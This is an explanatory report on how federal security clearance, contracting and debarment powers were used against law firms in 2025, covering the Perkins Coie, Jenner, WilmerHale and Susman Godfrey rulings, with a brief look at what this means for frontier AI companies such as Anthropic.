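# Security clearances and federal contracts as levers against disfavored firms: the 2025 law firm orders and what they mean for frontier AI companies

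## What clearances and contracts let the government do to a private firm

In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend the security clearances of several law firms, keep the firms' staff out of federal buildings and cut off federal contracts. His reasons included the firms' clients, hires and causes. Four firms sued and won in the district courts, and the government appealed. Nine other firms made deals. The companies that build the most capable AI models need the same kinds of permission to do government work. In 2026 the Pentagon used a related power to exclude one of them, Anthropic, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models.

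These cases involve two sorts of power. Security-access powers let officials decide who may handle protected information, systems or sites, and therefore who may do work that depends on them. Contracting powers let officials decide whom the government buys from and on what terms. Ordinarily, published rules govern both powers, and officials apply them to one person or company at a time.

### How a person gets a clearance

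A security clearance is an official finding that a named person may have access to classified information. People cannot apply on their own; a federal agency has to sponsor them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a primer written for Congress, an agency does so only for a position that requires access to classified material. A contractor first decides that an employee's job needs access and tells the agency it is working for, which then decides whether to open a case. About 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019. About 1.35 million of them were contractor staff or people the government could not identify as either contractors or government employees.

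*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organization RAND, divides security clearance vetting into six steps. The applicant gets a conditional job offer and a sponsor, then fills in a long questionnaire. The agency runs database checks and may grant an interim clearance while the rest of the vetting continues. An investigator compares the answers with records and, where the level of clearance calls for it, interviews the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, does more than 95 percent of these investigations. An adjudicator, who must be a federal employee, reads the file and decides. After that, automated checks of criminal, financial and travel records run for as long as the person holds the clearance.

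The adjudicator applies thirteen published guidelines, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computer systems. The adjudicator also weighs how recent a bad fact is, whether it forms a pattern and what mitigates it, so one bad fact does not settle the matter. Doubts go against the applicant, according to a companion guide from RAND. All thirteen guidelines are about the applicant, and none concerns whom the applicant's employer has sued, hired or represented.

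An applicant who is denied a clearance gets reasons and a chance to answer them. A provision of the U.S. Code (2006) requires the president to set uniform standards so that executive branch employees learn why the government is denying or ending their access and can respond before the decision becomes final. It also preserves agency heads' power to cut off access under other law when national security calls for it. The procedure is set by *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995), which President Bill Clinton signed, and by each agency's own rules. *The Whole-Person Concept*, a guide for cleared job seekers, says contractor staff have 20 days to answer the government's statement of reasons and 15 days to appeal. An appeals board inside the agency or an administrative judge hears the appeal, and courts generally do not intervene.

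The 2025 law firm orders, by contrast, suspended clearances without first making a finding about any individual. J. William Leonard, who once ran the office that oversees classification policy across the executive branch, gave expert evidence for the firms. He writes in The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President's Security Clearance Authority Affirmed* that the government acknowledged in its filings that the suspensions covered everyone at the firms, whatever their role or reason for holding a clearance. The president also suspended the clearances "pending a review" rather than revoking them. That choice matters because Congress provided a right to reasons and a reply when access is denied or terminated, yet a suspended lawyer also loses access to classified files immediately.

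### How a company gets one

A company needs its own facility clearance before it can do classified work. DCSA (2023) defines this as an administrative determination that a company is eligible for access to classified information. Like a person, a company cannot apply for itself. A government agency or a contractor that already holds a clearance has to sponsor it. Jones warns employers in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that nobody on the payroll may access classified information until one does. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 application packages a year, sends 67 percent back as incomplete, and publishes no processing time.

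A later briefing from DCSA (2025) lists eleven conditions. Some are plain facts, such as being organized and located in the United States. Others leave officials considerable discretion. The firm must have a record of integrity and lawful conduct, must not be under foreign ownership or influence "to a degree inconsistent with national interest", and must not pose an "unacceptable risk to national security interests". Key managers must also qualify for personal clearances, and neither they nor the business may be excluded from federal contracts. So an official who can suspend a chief executive's clearance, or debar the firm, can put the facility clearance in doubt without opening a case about the facility.

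Companies plan around this early. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide for start-ups, suggests that founders who may one day want classified work limit foreign investors, vet foreign customers carefully and put US citizens who can get clearances into key posts. Some set up a subsidiary that does only government work. A firm that arranges its ownership and management this way has a lot invested in the clearance before it wins its first contract.

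A person who loses a clearance could lose the work that requires it. The clearance itself costs little. In 2023 DCSA charged other agencies $5,410 for the more thorough of the two usual background investigations, and the applicant paid nothing. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, Justice Harry Blackmun (1988) describes the case of Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Navy submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied Egan a clearance in 1983 and removed him from his job because every position at the base counted as sensitive, which left nowhere to reassign him. A company faces the same problem on a larger scale. If a contract requires access to classified material and the company loses its facility clearance, its engineers cannot perform the contract, and the uncleared colleagues who support them lose that work too.

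### What the government can do as a customer

The government can also end most federal procurement contracts early, because they contain a clause that lets it do so "when it is in the Government's interest". This right is known as termination for convenience. A private buyer who ended a contract this way would usually be in breach. The Congressional Research Service's *The Government's Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025) traces the right to the Civil War, when the government wanted a way out of contracts it would not need in peacetime. The contractor must stop work at once and end any related subcontracts. It is typically paid its costs and a reasonable profit for work already done, plus the cost of winding down, but not the profit it expected from the rest of the contract.

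Courts have read "in the Government's interest" broadly. The phrase covers a change of plans, a cost overrun, and even a case in which "the business relationship between the parties was ruined". A contractor can take the matter to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims, but it must show bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. GAO, Congress's audit office, notes that proof of bad faith has to be clear and convincing. In practice that has meant showing that officials bore the contractor ill will or meant to injure it, and few contractors have done so.

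The mass contract terminations of 2025 have put some strain on this body of law. Haynes Boone's *Limitations on the Government's Right to Terminate Government Contracts for Convenience* cites a count by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, of 13,440 terminated contracts worth about $61 billion through early January 2026. Contractors of the US Agency for International Development sued over one batch, alleging that officials ended contracts en masse without reviewing them individually. The Court of Federal Claims refused to dismiss the suit, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) reports. The court ruled only on the complaint, before anything had been proved, but its decision suggests that speed and scale can help show bad faith. A firm that a president has denounced by name in a signed order would have evidence of ill will that most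 terminated contractors lack. If it won, though, it would recover only money, and only for the contracts it already held.

A firm that loses one contract can still bid for others unless the government debars it, which formally excludes it from federal contracts. *Subpart 9.4* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, allows agencies to debar only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment". The listed causes include fraud, bribery, bid-rigging, unpaid taxes and serious failure to perform, as well as any other cause "so serious or compelling" that it affects whether the firm is a responsible contractor.

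The procedure has several stages:

1. An official sends the firm a notice stating the reasons and the cause relied on.
2. The firm has 30 days to submit facts and argument in reply.
3. If the reply raises a genuine dispute over important facts, and the case does not rest on a conviction or civil judgment, the firm may appear with a lawyer, present witnesses and confront the agency's.
4. The official decides. Without a conviction or judgment, the evidence must make the cause more likely than not.

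A debarment generally lasts no more than three years, and it binds the whole executive branch unless an agency head gives compelling reasons in writing to keep dealing with the firm.

The timing weakens this protection, which is solid on paper. A firm goes onto the exclusion list when the agency *proposes* to debar it, so the damage starts with the notice, before the 30 days have run. Suspension, the temporary version, is even quicker. An official needs only "adequate evidence" and a finding that the government must act immediately, and the firm learns of the suspension only after it takes effect. A suspension can last 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask for more time, and longer if legal proceedings have begun. Existing contracts may continue unless the agency head decides otherwise, but agencies may not extend them or add new work without a written finding of compelling reasons.

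Some of this text is changing. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, issued interim replacements for the parts on contractor qualifications and on termination in *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). The next stage is a set of twelve proposed rules that together will revise the entire regulation, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

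Contract rules also affect companies that have never sold anything to the government. A federal contractor may not give an excluded firm a subcontract above $45,000 without a compelling reason. Off-the-shelf products are exempt, which could matter to a company that sells everyone the same software. Agencies can also require contractors to impose contract conditions on their own suppliers. Morgan Lewis describes an April 2026 clause, implementing Executive Order 14398, that contractors must include in every covered subcontract, at every tier, where the work takes place in the United States. A contractor that refuses to add the clause to an existing contract may have that contract terminated for convenience, and one that violates the clause may be debarred. Supply chain statutes, two of which the Pentagon used against Anthropic, let agencies exclude a supplier's products on security grounds.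 The law firm orders instead put pressure on the firms' clients by directing agencies to make contractors disclose any business they did with the firms.

### The legal limits

Judges defer most on clearances because of Egan's case. He appealed his removal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal appeals body. The Supreme Court considered what Blackmun himself called a narrow question, whether Congress had authorized the Board to review the substance of the Navy's decision on the clearance, and held that it had not. The Board could check that the Navy had in fact denied the clearance and whether a transfer was feasible, but not whether the denial was right.

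Blackmun's reasoning went beyond the statute. He wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that the president's authority over classified information comes mainly from his role as commander in chief. He argued that granting a clearance means predicting what someone might do under pressure, and that an outside body without expertise cannot sensibly decide how much risk is acceptable. But he added that courts hold back in these matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The Navy had also given Egan its reasons, let him inspect the evidence and reply, issued a written decision and allowed an appeal, and the case involved no claim that the Navy was punishing him for his speech.

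In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Louis Fisher (2009) observed that executive officials often cite *Egan* for broad and even unchecked presidential powers, though the case began as a question about what Congress intended. The government did so again in the law firm cases, relying on *Lee v. Garland*, in which the federal appeals court in Washington interpreted *Egan* broadly.

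Contractors have stronger legal protection. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), county commissioners in Kansas ended a trash hauler's contract after he publicly criticized them. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. Northlake*, decided the same day, an Illinois city dropped a towing company from its call list after the owner refused to donate to the mayor's campaign and backed the mayor's opponent. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation much as it protects public employees, even where officials could have ended the arrangement for no reason at all. In *Umbehr*, the Court left open whether this protection extends to bidders with no existing relationship with the government, which matters to any company seeking its first federal contract.

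*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) deals with government pressure through third parties. The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's top financial regulator, had pressured insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its advocacy. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that officials may argue against a viewpoint and try to persuade others, but may not coerce private companies in order to punish that viewpoint. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the Court that "a government official cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly" (quoted in MTSU's encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*). The Court ruled only that the allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

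Behind these cases is the law of First Amendment retaliation: official punishment of a person or firm because of protected speech, association or petitioning of the courts. A plaintiff has to show three things:

1. It did something the First Amendment protects.
2. The government took action against it serious enough to deter a person of ordinary firmness from doing the same again.
3. The protected conduct caused the government's action.

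Most disputes are over the third, since officials seldom write down a bad motive. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), even after a plaintiff shows that its speech was a substantial reason for the action, the government can win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Against a contractor, the government can also win by showing that its interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. A plaintiff that prevails can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop or undo the act. For a firm that is losing clients every week, an injunction is worth more than damages years later.

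### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm has 1,000 staff and revenue of $500 million a year, or $500,000 per person. Twenty of its staff hold clearances. Its own federal contracts bring in $10 million, and a quarter of its revenue comes from clients that are federal contractors.

| Lever | Revenue at risk | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the 20 clearances | $10 million | 2% |
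| The same, if each cleared person keeps four colleagues busy | $50 million | 10% |
| Cancel the firm's own federal contracts | $10 million | 2% |
| Push clients that are federal contractors to leave | $125 million | 25% |

Pressure on clients would cost the most by a wide margin. Not every client would leave, but even if only half did, the loss would be $62.5 million, more than the higher of the two estimates for lost clearances. For lost clearances to cost as much as losing the whole client group, each cleared person would have to account for the work of more than twelve people.

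Even a small risk of losing federal contracts can be enough to make a client leave the firm. Suppose a client earns $400 million a year from the Pentagon and pays the firm $2 million. A 1 percent chance of losing the federal money costs the client $4 million on average, twice the firm's entire bill, and another firm will do the work for about the same price. A client that wants to avoid that risk may switch firms even if it doesn't expect the government to win in court.

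The lever that judges are most reluctant to review therefore does little of the damage to this firm, and the most harmful one conflicts with *Vullo*. For a defense software company, the lever judges are reluctant to review would do the most damage. If 600 of its 1,000 staff worked on classified projects, losing the facility clearance would take away most of its income, and the government would cite *Egan* to defend against the lawsuit.

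## Perkins Coie: the order and the first ruling against it

Trump's first move against a law firm was narrower than the orders that followed. On February 25, 2025, he signed a memorandum about Covington & Burling, *Suspension of Security Clearances and Evaluation of Government Contracts*. Some of the firm's lawyers had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who investigated whether Trump had interfered with the transfer of power after the 2020 election and kept classified information after leaving office. Trump told agencies to suspend the clearances of one partner, Peter Koski, and of everyone else at the firm who had assisted Smith in that job. The suspensions would last while officials reviewed their roles, "if any", in "the weaponization of the judicial process". He also told agencies to end any work the firm did for them, as far as the law allowed, and to review its contracts.

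The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memorandum objected that Covington had given Smith $140,000 in free legal services. A Covington spokesperson told Goudsward (2025), a reporter, that the firm was defending Smith in his personal capacity and had taken him on when it became clear the government would investigate him.

The clearance part of the memorandum affected only people who had worked on one matter, so Covington lawyers who had never helped Smith kept their clearances. The firm's clients did not have to disclose anything. The review doesn't seem to have moved quickly. Two months later, at a hearing in the Perkins Coie case, the government's lawyer did not know how far it had progressed or whether anyone had regained a clearance.

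### What the executive order told agencies to do

On March 6, Trump issued an order against an entire firm, Perkins Coie. The firm was founded in Seattle in 1912 and had about 2,500 staff, roughly 1,200 of them lawyers. Executive Order 14230, *Addressing Risks From Perkins Coie LLP* (Federal Register, 2025), has six sections, and Trump used it as the model for the other law firm orders.

In Section 1 of the order, Trump accuses the firm of "dishonest and dangerous activity" on three grounds. The first is that, while representing Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, it hired Fusion GPS, a research company that compiled a dossier on Trump and Russia, which he calls false. The second is that it worked with donors including George Soros to overturn election laws, and that a court sanctioned its lawyers in one of those cases. The third is that it discriminated by race in hiring, promotion and fellowships.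 The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the order added a fourth ground, that Perkins Coie had filed lawsuits against the Trump administration. The firm had sued a month earlier on behalf of transgender service members.

Much of the conduct cited in the order was old. Judge Beryl Howell's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts. Marc Elias, who led the Clinton work, left the firm in 2021, and everyone involved in hiring Fusion GPS had been gone for at least three years. The sanction was $8,700 for one duplicative motion, shared among three lawyers who have since left. Trump had already sued the firm, Clinton and others over the Russia allegations in 2022. A judge dismissed the case within six months, and the court later ordered Trump and one of his lawyers to pay more than $900,000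 for bringing it.

The link between these grounds and the penalties is thin. At the end of Section 1, Trump writes that people who discriminate and hide it have given "good cause to conclude" that they should not have access to the nation's secrets or federal money. This connects the clearances to the firm's hiring practices, but he never alleges in the order that anyone at Perkins Coie mishandled classified information.

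Section 2 of the order required agencies to immediately suspend any active clearance held by anyone at the firm, pending a review of whether it was "consistent with the national interest". About 24 people held one. A dozen had military or other public service backgrounds, two needed theirs as military reservists, and four were not lawyers. Agencies also had to stop providing the firm with government property and services, including the secure rooms where people read classified files. The government's lawyers later argued that the restriction on property and services covered only those connected with national security, but the instructions that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to agencies on March 7 contained no such limit.

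Section 4 is about diversity programs and does not name Perkins Coie. It directs the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, to review the practices of "large, influential, or industry leading law firms". It also directs the attorney general to investigate those that do business with federal bodies.

Section 5 required agency heads to issue guidance limiting the firm's staff's access to federal buildings where that access would threaten national security or be "inconsistent with the interests of the United States". They also had to limit officials' contact with the staff. Agencies could not hire any of the firm's employees, from partners to mail room staff, without a waiver from the agency head. These limits affect almost all of a large commercial firm's work. In its complaint, Perkins Coie (2025) counted nearly 1,000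 active matters that involved dealing with more than 90 agencies, and over 5,000 pending applications at the patent office.

Section 6 is the usual closing language, including an instruction to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law".

### How the pressure moved to the clients

Section 3 did the most commercial damage. It works in five steps:

1. Agencies require their contractors to disclose any business they do with Perkins Coie, and whether it relates to the government contract.
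2. Agency heads review every contract they have with the firm or with a company that disclosed a tie to it.
3. They end, as far as the law allows, any contract "for which Perkins Coie has been hired to perform any service".
4. They bring their other funding decisions into line with the administration's priorities.
5. Within 30 days they report to OMB on these contracts and what they did about them.

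Taken alone, the third step is fairly narrow. A company that used Perkins Coie for a trademark dispute and another firm for its Pentagon work could keep the Pentagon contract. But it had to disclose the trademark work unless it moved that work to another firm, and the fourth step gave officials a reason to review anything it sold them. The White House made the aim clear in its fact sheet, which announced that the government would "prohibit funding contractors that use Perkins Coie LLP".

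None of this required Perkins Coie to have a government contract, and the government's lawyers argued in court that the firm had not shown it held one or meant to bid. But its fifteen largest clients by revenue all held federal contracts or subcontracts and competed for more. Together they accounted for "almost a quarter of the firm's revenue", or roughly $300 million a year, based on the legal news site Above the Law's figure of about $1.26 billion for the firm's 2024 gross revenue. The political law group, whose past work had annoyed Trump, brought in about 0.5 percent of revenue, or some $6 million. The 24 clearance holders made up about 1 percent of the staff.

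Clients started to leave within hours. The order was in force for less than a week before a court blocked parts of it, and in that time:

- a client of seven years, with seven open matters, told the firm it could no longer represent it in litigation or before the relevant agency
- a federal official refused to let the firm's lawyers attend a meeting, and the client, which had already generated more than $1 million in fees, hired other lawyers
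- a major government contractor, a client for 35 years, moved two matters elsewhere
- a client since 2018 withdrew all its work, and so did a coalition of four others

A Justice Department lawyer also canceled a meeting, citing the order. Two more clients, with 45 open matters between them, were thinking about leaving. A partner swore that the lost revenue was "significant", and the government disputed this only as an inference. The partner gave no total, so the court record doesn't show how much the firm lost. Above the Law later reported staff layoffs and suggested that the order might have caused them, but its sources were anonymous.

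### The restraining order

Perkins Coie sued on March 11. The next day, Howell ruled from the bench and granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency injunction that keeps things as they are early in a case. She said the executive order was clearly intended to punish the firm, according to Michigan Public (2025).

The restraining order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) covered Sections 1, 3 and 5. It barred agencies from enforcing those sections or using Trump's accusations in dealing with the firm or its clients, and it required them to withdraw the disclosure requests they had sent to contractors. The order did not cover the clearances or the diversity inquiry because the firm had not asked the court to address them. The court therefore did not have to consider *Egan* in an emergency hearing, and the order still dealt with the cause of most of the client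 losses. But agencies remained free to suspend the clearances in the meantime.

The government complied grudgingly. It told all agencies to stop enforcing the three sections, but at first only the seven agencies named in the suit had to tell contractors that the disclosure requests were withdrawn. Howell had to clarify that her order covered the rest. The attorney general and the head of OMB then issued new guidance calling her ruling "erroneous" and repeating the phrase "dishonest and dangerous", though she had barred agencies from using those accusations. The government's lawyer conceded that this went beyond what compliance required.

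On March 21 the government asked Howell to step aside. It accused her of a "pattern of hostility" toward Trump, citing her role in earlier matters connected with the Russia investigations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She refused five days later and described the motion as speculation and innuendo.

The two sides agreed to keep the restraining order in place and go straight to final rulings without exchanging further evidence. On May 2, Howell granted Perkins Coie summary judgment, a final ruling without trial that a judge may issue when the important facts are undisputed. It was the first of four such rulings on the law firm orders.

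### Retaliation and viewpoint discrimination

The government mainly argued that it had acted as a customer and an employer, and that anyone in that position may choose whom to deal with. It relied on the balancing test in *Umbehr*, the trash hauler's case, which gives deference to the government's interests as a buyer. It also argued that racial discrimination is not protected speech, and that a court may not stop a president from saying what he thinks of a law firm.

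Howell largely agreed on the last point. Trump had attacked the firm for years, and it had never sued him for that. She wrote that the suit was about what the government meant to do to the firm because of his opinions of it. The government's lawyer had also called the statements in Section 1 a presidential "finding" from which Sections 3 and 5 flowed, which made those statements hard to present as mere opinion.

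The *Umbehr* defense conflicted with another of the government's arguments. To get the challenge to Section 3 dismissed, the government had said that Perkins Coie was not a contractor and so had suffered no injury. Howell accepted that the firm was not a contractor and concluded that the ordinary rule against retaliation applied instead of the *Umbehr* balancing test. She added in a footnote that the government would have failed that test too, because it had offered no evidence of a legitimate interest. A company that sells directly to the government could not count on avoiding the test this way.

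She then considered the three parts of a retaliation claim one by one. Representing clients in court is protected speech, and working with a candidate or a donor is protected association, so most of Trump's stated reasons were, on their face, about protected conduct.

To support the discrimination charge, the government pointed to a 2023 lawsuit over the firm's fellowships, which the plaintiff had dropped after the firm confirmed that the fellowships were open to everyone. It also cited a 2019 press release in which the firm adopted the Mansfield Rule, a commitment to make underrepresented lawyers at least 30 percent of the candidates considered for senior posts. The government's lawyer acknowledged that using the rule in interviews "maybe isn't so problematic". There was no evidence of an unlawful hiring decision, and Howell concluded that the government was really objecting to the firm's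 public support for diversity.

As evidence of deterrence, Howell had the lost clients and the deals that other large firms had made to escape similar orders.

Causation was easier to prove than usual because Trump had put his reasons in writing. The government instead attributed the clearance suspensions to national security, citing the firm's contacts with Fusion GPS in 2016. But nobody at the firm who held a clearance had been involved in that work. J. William Leonard, the firm's expert on clearances, said in his report that officials judge each person on their own conduct. On the day of the April hearing, Trump posted that he was acting over "the conduct of a specific member of this firm". Howell also noted that Trump had withdrawn a nearly identical order against Paul Weiss after seven days, in return for promises unrelated to security.

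The government had a stronger argument on the diversity inquiry. It said the EEOC would have looked at law firms anyway, since Trump had told agencies in January to act against illegal diversity programs in the private sector. The EEOC sent its letter to Perkins Coie on March 17 and announced that day that it had also written to 19 other firms, which supports this account. Howell answered that the EEOC may open such an investigation only after someone files a sworn charge, and nobody had. She treated the missing charge as a sign that the inquiry came from the order, though it more clearly shows that the inquiry was irregular. The order's text gave her better evidence that Perkins Coie was a particular target, since the practices listed in Section 4 closely match the accusations in Section 1.

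### How Howell got past *Egan*

The government had a strong precedent on clearances. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), an FBI employee who had lost his clearance after failing polygraph tests brought constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Howell, applied the reasoning of *Egan* and held that courts may not hear even constitutional challenges to a decision to deny or revoke someone's clearance. If that rule covers every clearance decision, courts may not examine the motive behind Section 2.

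Howell gave four reasons why the rule did not reach this case:

- Perkins Coie was challenging a general policy toward everyone at one firm. Earlier rulings had left room for challenges to policies, as opposed to individual decisions. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), for example, the Supreme Court distinguished a claim that the CIA had dismissed one man for being gay from a claim that it had a policy against all gay employees.
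- A court could decide the case without predicting anyone's behavior. It only had to ask whether the government had acted from a forbidden motive, which judges do all the time.
- In *Egan*, *Lee* and the other cases the government cited, trained officials had examined facts about one person and given that person some kind of hearing. Nobody had done that here.
- Trump had invoked "the national interest" and never national security as the reason for Section 2's suspensions. Asked to define the national interest, the government's lawyer could not.

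The second and third reasons are the most persuasive because courts defer to expert judgments, and there is nothing to defer to if no expert has made one. The first has weaker support than it seems to. One of the D.C. Circuit cases she cited only assumed that a blanket policy would be unconstitutional, and she took another passage from a single judge's concurrence. The fourth depends on how the order is worded, so a president could meet it by writing "national security" into the next one.

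The government also argued that the challenge came too early, because the clearances were suspended only pending review and might all be restored. Howell replied, citing *Vullo*, that the threat itself was the injury, whatever officials did afterward.

Her reasoning does not limit the president's power over individual clearances. If officials had opened 24 separate files and found a reason in each to revoke the clearance, *Lee* would probably have barred the firm from challenging the revocations in court, even if everyone suspected the motive. That process would have taken longer, and investigators would have had to attach their names to the reasons. Her distinction between a policy and an individual decision is now at issue in the appeal.

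### Disclosure, equal treatment and the right to counsel

Section 3's disclosure rule failed on a separate ground. People have a First Amendment right to keep some of their associations private, and Howell held that this right covers a client's relationship with its lawyers. To force disclosure, the government must show that its demand is substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored to it. The order covered all business with the firm and applied to every contractor, whether it sold classified military equipment or paper clips. According to Howell, the government made no effort to explain how the rule met the test. A rule limited to work on the government's own contracts would have been easier to defend, since a purchaser might reasonably want to know who is doing that work.

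Howell also found that the government had denied the firm equal protection by singling it out without a rational basis. The government argued that Perkins Coie differed from contractors that do not run unlawful diversity programs. Howell thought the right comparison was with other law firms. More than 360 of them had earned certification under the Mansfield Rule in 2023–24, and Trump had targeted only a few.

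The right-to-counsel claims belonged to the firm's clients. In five years Perkins Coie had represented more than 80 people and companies in federal criminal matters. Defense lawyers cannot negotiate a plea without talking to prosecutors. The government answered that the limits in Section 5 were not yet known, because agencies had not written their guidance, and that access would end only where it harmed the country's interests. Its lawyer pointed out that people had managed with letters, email and phone calls during the pandemic, but he could not promise that agencies would allow any of these.

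Howell found that the order violated the right to counsel under the Sixth Amendment, which covers criminal cases, and the Fifth, which protects the right to hire a lawyer in civil cases. She based this on effects the order had already had. Officials had canceled two meetings in the four business days before the restraining order, and clients had to choose between their lawyers and their standing with the government. She did not decide whether suspending a lawyer's clearance also interferes with that right, because nobody had offered evidence of a case in which it had.

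### Due process and vagueness

The due process claim was simpler. The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away a protected liberty, and Howell held that petitioning the government, including by suing it, is such a liberty. Perkins Coie learned of both the accusations and the penalties when the White House released the order. Howell considered the retaliation complete when Trump issued the order, although the government could argue that the order began a review and that agencies had not finished deciding. She cited *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), in which the D.C. Circuit held that a foreign-owned company was entitled to a chance to rebut the findings behind an order stopping its deal, even though national security was at stake.

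Howell's holding that the order was too vague is probably her most debatable. A civil rule is void for vagueness only if it is so indefinite that it amounts to no standard at all. The government argued that the order referred to categories protected by civil rights law, a standard lawyers know how to apply. Howell answered that neither the order nor the government's lawyers had explained which diversity practices were unlawful. In its briefs, the government had variously accused the firm of discriminating, said it "appears to have" done so, and called for an investigation into whether it had.

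A good argument against applying the vagueness doctrine here is that it exists to ensure private people know what they may not do, while executive orders mostly instruct officials. In March a federal appeals court in Virginia had let two of Trump's broader diversity orders take effect during an appeal, and its chief judge wrote that vagueness did not settle the matter where the orders only directed the executive branch. Howell distinguished that case because here Trump had already found a named firm guilty and ordered penalties.

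The firm also claimed that Trump had taken over the work of the courts by judging and punishing it himself. She left that claim undecided because the other eight already entitled the firm to everything it had asked for.

### What the firm won

Howell declared the order unconstitutional and permanently barred agencies from enforcing Sections 1 through 5, including the clearance suspensions she had not addressed in March. She also required agencies to undo what they had already done under the order. An injunction was the only remedy that could help much, because sovereign immunity, the rule that the federal government cannot be sued for money without its consent, kept the firm from recovering the fees it had lost, but the injunction did not oblige the clients who left in March to return.

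The final order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) protects Perkins Coie and its affiliates, partners, employees and agents. The government asked whether it went further, and Judge Howell confirmed on May 20 that it did not cover other law firms or the profession in general, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The EEOC could therefore keep questioning other large firms under Section 4, and any firm that received an executive order with the same wording had to bring its own case.

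## Jenner, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey: three more rulings

Between March 25 and April 9, 2025, Trump signed three more orders modeled on the one against Perkins Coie, naming Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Each firm sued within three days in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, and each won a permanent injunction. Judge Loren AliKhan decided the last case, *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). She wrote that every court to consider such an order had found "grave constitutional violations" and blocked it in full. She was right about the results, but the judges did not all find the same violations, and one had at first left the clearance suspensions in place.

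### What Trump held against each firm

Trump signed the order against Jenner, a litigation firm of about 900 people, on March 25. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes the order's grievances in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025). Trump complained that the firm had been "thrilled" to rehire "the unethical Andrew Weissmann", a former prosecutor. Weissmann had worked for Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, and had written a book critical of Trump. He left Jenner in 2021. Trump also objected to the firm's unpaid work for transgender people and asylum seekers. Jenner was challenging two of his executive orders on their behalf and had won early rulings in both cases.

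The WilmerHale order followed on March 27. Trump accused the firm of employing lawyers who "weaponize the prosecutorial power to upend the democratic process", meaning Mueller and colleagues who had joined the firm with him. Mueller, too, had already left. Trump also called the firm partisan, which doesn't fit its record very well. According to Judge Richard Leon's opinion in *Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr v. Executive Office of the President* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), WilmerHale sued the first Trump administration at least 45 times, the Biden administration at least 97 times and the Obama administration at least 125.

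The April 9 order targeted Susman Godfrey, a trial firm with just over 230 lawyers. Trump accused it of leading efforts to "weaponize the American legal system and degrade the quality of American elections", without saying which cases he meant. Both sides in the lawsuit took him to mean the firm's election-related work. Susman represents Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, in defamation suits over false claims that its machines were rigged against Trump in 2020. It also defended Arizona's secretary of state and Wisconsin's governor in suits over that election. Trump also accused the firm of funding groups that weaken the military and of offering money and jobs only to "students of color".

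The penalties barely changed from one order to the next, but Section 4, which had set up the discrimination inquiry in the Perkins Coie order, shrank to a single sentence saying that nothing in the new order limited that inquiry. The government's lawyers argued that this sentence had no effect, but the White House had announced in its fact sheet that officials would review Jenner's practices. Section 5 also changed in the Jenner order, where Trump told agencies not to hire the firm's employees, "including but not limited to Andrew Weissmann", even though Weissmann was not an employee of the firm.

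Pressure on clients threatened a larger share of revenue at Jenner and WilmerHale than at Perkins Coie. Jenner earned more than 40 percent of its revenue from federal contractors, subcontractors and their affiliates. WilmerHale's 25 largest clients included 21 with federal contracts, which brought in nearly $500 million in 2024, over 30 percent of the firm's revenue. One new client dropped WilmerHale because of the order and several others paused work, although Leon had blocked the contract section within a day. Susman could not name a client that had left, which AliKhan found unsurprising because she had issued a restraining order within a week.

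### Bates on orthodoxy and lawyers' speech

Bates opened his May 23 ruling with a line from *West Virginia v. Barnette*, the 1943 Supreme Court case about compulsory flag salutes, that no official "can prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics." He was less concerned with punishment for Jenner's old cases than with the effect on the cases it would take next. The Paul Weiss deal had shown Jenner that it could escape the order too if it gave up some of its speech. Retaliation is usually a single punishment, but Bates called this retaliation "ongoing and avoidable" and compared it to an informal system of censorship.

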